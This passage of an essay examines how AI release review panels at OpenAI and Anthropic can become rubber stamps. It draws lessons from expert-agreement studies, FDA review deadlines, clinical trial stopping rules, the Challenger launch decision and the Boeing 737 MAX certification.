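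The AI improved the experts' estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases it led an expert to replace a good estimate with a bad one. This happened no more often under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts moved further towards the AI's number. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

This suggests that a shorter deadline would give the person or AI system that drafted the report more influence over a panel. It doesn't show how many days a panel needs, since making an estimate about one image differs greatly from deliberating for a week. A panel might also spend extra days waiting for colleagues or repeating the same arguments.

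### Private verdicts and structured discussion

Several opinions are better than one only if their errors differ. Suppose each reviewer's estimate has the same typical error, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of $c$. The average of $n$ estimates then has this fraction of one reviewer's error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)c}$$

| Reviewers | Unrelated errors ($c = 0$) | Partly shared ($c = 0.5$) | Mostly shared ($c = 0.8$) |
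|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 82% | 93% |
| 5 | 45% | 77% | 92% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% | 91% |

Three reviewers with unrelated errors are more accurate as a group than ten whose errors are half shared. If the chair speaks first and everyone else adjusts to her view, a large panel may be hardly better than the chair alone. Reviewers should therefore write down a verdict before they talk. This takes almost no effort, but it can't remove the errors that come from all reading the same report.

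In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. In *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), Rowe and Wright reviewed experiments on the method and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of first opinions in 12 studies and less accurate in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one. The record is good, but many of the experiments differed from a release panel because they used students and asked questions with known answers.

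Risk analysts already use a variant for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert studies the same material and gives a private estimate with written reasons. The group then discusses where the estimates differ most, and each expert may revise their own. The experts don't have to agree, so dissenters aren't under pressure to give in just to end the meeting.

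A release panel could do this within a week. If all five members privately rated a model as far below a threshold, they might not need to meet. If they split, they could start by discussing where they disagreed. A full Delphi study can take much longer. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, ran its first round in September 2025 and its second in October.

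That study also shows how arbitrary a definition of "consensus" can be. For some of its five-point ratings, it required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. In a panel of five, all members would have to be within one point of the median and at least four would have to match it. A slightly looser definition would count some of the same answers as consensus.

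Some researchers have replaced the experts with language models, which is much faster. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used them to estimate how well evidence supports the claims in a safety case. But copies of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes, so they belong towards the right-hand side of the table.

### How far safety experts agree

*FUSE* offers the most encouraging result. Its three experts independently scored 50 transcripts from tests of models' defences and 50 responses from tests of harm. Their scores agreed closely, at 0.91 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When they turned the scores into verdicts, agreement fell to about 0.7 on a similar scale that corrects for chance. Similar scores can still fall on different sides of a cut-off. For a yes-or-no verdict with both answers equally common, 0.7 would mean that two experts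 disagree about 15% of the time.

In a study by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented messages written as if from people with mental health problems. The psychiatrists had similar training and used a shared scoring guide, yet their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

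Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different priorities and weren't being careless. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third paid most attention to cultural background. More time or a clearer guide might not have made them agree, and their average rating would have represented none of these views.

The two studies' results may differ because they asked different kinds of question. Judging whether a response contains dangerous chemistry is mainly a technical matter, but judging whether it would help a distressed stranger also depends on values and on facts the reader can't see. A release decision involves both kinds of judgment. Reviewers might agree on whether a model gave correct laboratory instructions and still disagree on whether that amounts to "meaningful" help for a novice.

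There seems to be no published study in which AI safety experts separately judged the same capability report against a threshold. Anthropic's staff surveys come closest, but some respondents had a different threshold in mind. A 2021 experiment at the NeurIPS conference is a good model for such a study. The conference sent about 10% of its submitted papers to two independent committees. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that their agreement on which papers to accept was only 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

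OpenAI releases only about seven main models a year, so sending one in ten to a second panel would take far too long to produce useful results. OpenAI could instead give old reports, with the names removed, to reviewers who had not seen them. Some reviewers would recognise the model and remember that it had been released, so reports on little-known or unreleased models would make a better test.

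## Other approval systems that work against a clock

Drug regulators, clinical trial monitoring committees, NASA and aviation authorities have all had to approve risky things by a deadline. Researchers and official investigators have studied some of those approvals closely, often because people died.

### Drug review deadlines

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of that year, drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews, and the FDA works to deadlines. The deadline is six months for a priority drug, such as one that would significantly improve on existing treatments. For other drugs it was 12 months at first and 10 from 1997. The FDA is supposed to decide nine in ten applications on time. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012),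 in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that if it missed this target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in staff funding.

The FDA can also meet a deadline by sending an application back to the company. This is presumably why reviews still took an average of 19 months in 2001, down from 33 in 1991, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

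*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Fourteen percent of the near-deadline drugs later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label, compared with 3 percent of the others.

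Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Just over three months after the study appeared, Carpenter published a correction, described in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. He admitted that his team had missed "four or five" black-box warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

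The gap remained, but it depends on few drugs: about 13 in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be 11% and 7%. The two sides also disagreed about which drugs counted as near the deadline. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA's drug centre, said the vast majority of approvals came at or just before the deadline, while Carpenter counted only 28%. If Throckmorton was right, approval near the deadline is weak evidence of haste.

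Carpenter tried again in 2012 with different colleagues and more data. They first showed that the deadlines affected the timing of FDA approvals. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and by the eighth month the rate had dropped nearly twelvefold. Approvals did not peak this way before the Act.

They then looked at 337 drugs and found that those approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors that imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

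Carpenter and colleagues suspected that the damage happened at the end of the review, when staff settle the wording of the label and may consult outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under the deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. The incentives also favour haste, because a missed deadline is visible immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

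Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, rejected the 2012 result. They found errors in the data and said the analysis had left out obvious confounding factors. After they corrected for both, the link was no longer robust or statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency's critics and its defenders each had reason to dislike the conclusion they were checking. A later paper, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017), concluded that most easily measured facts about a review don't predict later safety problems. It said these problems might therefore be unavoidable with the data reviewers have, in which case more time alone wouldn't have helped.

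Downing, Shah and colleagues, a different team, found the same link in 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010, according to their 2017 abstract, which katheride reproduced in *Hot Topics*. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among drugs approved near the deadline, but less than half as frequent among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. The quick reviews probably did better because easy cases finish early, so a fast sign-off is not in itself a bad sign.

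The Act did not clearly make drugs more dangerous overall, either. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, found no significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings between drugs approved before the Act and after it. Both results can be true, because the fees paid for more reviewers, which might have improved the average review even while the deadline made some reviews worse.

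Regulators also rush when nobody has set them a deadline. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found that 18.6% of drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs. They were no more novel, and companies did not seem to have timed their applications for December. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so an official target wouldn't explain the pattern either. Cohen and colleagues thought the most likely explanation was that reviewers wanted to finish pending work before the end of the year.

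They proposed a "holding tank", in which a drug approved during a busy period would get one more review before going on sale. They did not claim that rushing does net harm. If regulators are normally too cautious, hurried approvals might help more patients than they hurt, and the data don't include the patients who benefited.

The bunching of approvals is well established, but the link to safety is disputed, though plausible. Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, and a difficult drug could both take until the last month to review and cause trouble later. An AI company therefore shouldn't use the 6.9 to estimate the harm from its own launch dates. The December result is more relevant to AI companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic set no formal deadline for sign-off and might think this protects their reviewers.

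### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Clinical trials combine a fixed rule with a panel's judgment. While a trial is running, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results at planned intervals. The researchers and the drug company usually don't see these interim results. The committee can recommend stopping the trial early if the drug is clearly working or clearly harmful.

Checking a drug trial's results repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. If the drug does nothing, a single test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A committee that ran the test at five successive checks and stopped at the first "significant" result would get a false alarm about 14% of the time.

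Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. They made the cut-off very strict at first and relaxed it as data accumulated. With $K$ equally spaced checks, the cut-off at check $k$ is

$$z_k = C\sqrt{\frac{K}{k}}$$

Here $z$ is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, and the constant $C$ keeps the total false-alarm rate at 5%. For five checks, $C$ is about 2.04. In this invented trial, at every check, 20% of patients on the placebo and 11% of those on the drug have died.

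| Check | Deaths on placebo | Deaths on drug | $z$ | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 1.76 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40 of 200 | 22 of 200 | 2.49 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60 of 300 | 33 of 300 | 3.05 | 2.63 |
| 4 | not reached | not reached | | 2.28 |
| 5 | not reached | not reached | | 2.04 |

With the ordinary cut-off of 1.96, the committee would have stopped the trial at the second check. The boundary requires it to wait for the third. If the trial runs to the end, the final cut-off is 2.04, so the early checks make the final test only slightly stricter.

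The committee may still depart from the boundary, because the boundary usually covers one outcome, while the committee also sees side effects, missing data and results from other trials. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US research programme, tested oestrogen in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. By early 2004 the results showed more strokes and no protection against heart disease. The results had not crossed any stopping boundary, and the monitoring committee was divided. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for the trial, still stopped it about a year early because it considered the extra strokes unacceptable in healthy women.

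The committee for CHARM, a group of trials of the heart drug candesartan, departed from its rule in the other direction, letting the trials continue after an early difference in deaths passed the agreed level for stopping. By the end, the reduction in deaths had shrunk to 9% and just missed ordinary statistical significance. In both cases the rule was still useful, because the people who departed from it had to explain why.

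AI developers could copy some of this, for instance by withholding early test scores from the product team or writing down before testing how many attempts a model gets. If a rule-out test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model, and staff may repeat it until it gives a low score, five independent attempts raise that chance to 23%. Developers can't copy the boundary itself. Random assignment lets statisticians work out how $z$ behaves when a drug does nothing, but nobody knows what scores harmless models would get on a biology test, so a cut-off of 60% has no known false-alarm rate.

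### Challenger

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. They did not want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch.

NASA's booster managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a private break, overruled their engineers and signed a recommendation to launch. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

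The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, concluded that Thiokol had changed its position at NASA's urging to accommodate a major customer. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove that the launch was unsafe. In a normal review, those who wanted to fly had to show that it was safe. The engineers lost the argument under this reversed burden of proof because they had worrying evidence but no proof.

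Their evidence was stronger than the people at the meeting realised. The discussion covered only flights with damaged O-rings, and damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The commission looked at all the flights. All four with joint temperatures of 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. With the full list of flights, the participants could have calculated this in a few minutes.

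More time might have helped, but the commission also found faults that a longer meeting wouldn't have fixed. In July 1985 NASA made the O-ring problem a formal constraint on launching, but its booster manager then waived the constraint for every later flight. The senior officials who gave the final approval for Challenger didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching, or that its engineers still objected. They may have signed in good faith on a file that left out the disagreement.

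### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor gave it a false reading.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees did much of the checking. US law allows the FAA to delegate this work to a manufacturer's own staff, who act as the agency's representatives. They know the design better than a visiting official could, and the FAA has too few engineers to check everything. But Boeing paid them and could affect their careers. The final report of the House transportation committee, published in September 2020, cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of these representatives said they had perceived undue pressure and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

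The committee also described intense pressure to catch up with a rival Airbus model. Boeing managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room.

A late change made MCAS dangerous. Boeing first designed it to act gently and only in rare high-speed conditions. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further, without making sure the FAA's specialists understood the change. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. According to the House committee, Boeing had learned from a 2012 simulator session that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to react could lose the aircraft. Some of the representatives knew of this result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the FAA.

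An AI company could make the same mistake by judging an update too small to need a new review. In Boeing's case, the people who judged the change minor were wrong, and the reviewers who might have corrected them weren't looking at it.

In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA power to approve the people a manufacturer chooses as its representatives. It kept delegation.

### Differences from AI review

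The FDA and the FAA have legal authority to refuse an approval, although the FAA's approval of the Boeing 737 MAX showed that authority isn't sufficient. OpenAI's and Anthropic's panels have no such authority and answer to the people whose product they are judging. American review of their models before release is voluntary.

Regulators of drugs and aircraft also learn what happens after approval. Even so, data on 314 drugs did not settle the argument between the FDA and its critics. At seven main models a year, OpenAI would need about 45 years to release that many, and if all went well, there would be no catastrophes to count.

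Some differences favour the AI companies. NASA couldn't recall Challenger after lift-off, but a company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours. A hurried approval is less dangerous if someone keeps monitoring the model and is willing to withdraw it.

### Signs that outsiders could look for

These cases suggest some indirect signs that a panel has become a rubber stamp.

| Sign | Elsewhere | At OpenAI and Anthropic |
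|---|---|---|
| Refusals and changes | FDA approves about 60% of new drug applications | some cases public, total unknown |
| Bunching | drug approvals before deadlines and in December | release dates public, approval dates not |
| Burden of proof | reversed before the Challenger launch | visible in policies, rarely in practice |
| Appointment of reviewers | Boeing's own staff checked the MAX | mostly public |
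| Recorded dissent | top NASA officials never heard of it | largely internal |

The 60% figure that Cohen and colleagues cite would be a misleading target. Nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach approval, so companies have already dropped most of the failures. OpenAI is publicly known to have refused one of the eight main models it planned to release between December 2025 and November 2026, and it may have quietly dropped others. A more informative measure would be how often a review changes the terms of a release. Outsiders can see some of these changes, such as the limits on Astra's hacking abilities. As with NASA's waivers, it would also be useful to know how often a company has set aside one of its own conditions.

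OpenAI launched six main models in a row, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra, on a Thursday. Reviews don't naturally finish on the same day of the week, so OpenAI evidently chooses the exact date to fit its launch calendar. This is ordinary business practice and harmless if the panel has finished by Monday. If the panel often finishes on Wednesday night, reviewers are probably working to meet the launch date. OpenAI doesn't publish the sign-off dates that would show which is happening.

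Precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof that Thiokol's engineers faced, because uncertainty leads to more safeguards. But practice can differ from policy. In Anthropic's staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, only the people with the worrying view had to defend it, as Thiokol's engineers did, though with much less at stake.

How reviewers are appointed is the easiest sign of their independence to check. OpenAI's CEO or a delegate picks its panel, and at Anthropic the company's own executives make the decision. Neither arrangement proves that the reviewers are weak, but outsiders should expect more evidence of independence from them than from a drug trial committee whose members have no stake in the drug.

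Dissent is the hardest thing to see from outside. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish its panel's recommendation, but Anthropic has published some awkward details, such as its survey counts. With each release, a company could also report how many reviewers disagreed with the decision and whether the person who signed off had read their reasons.
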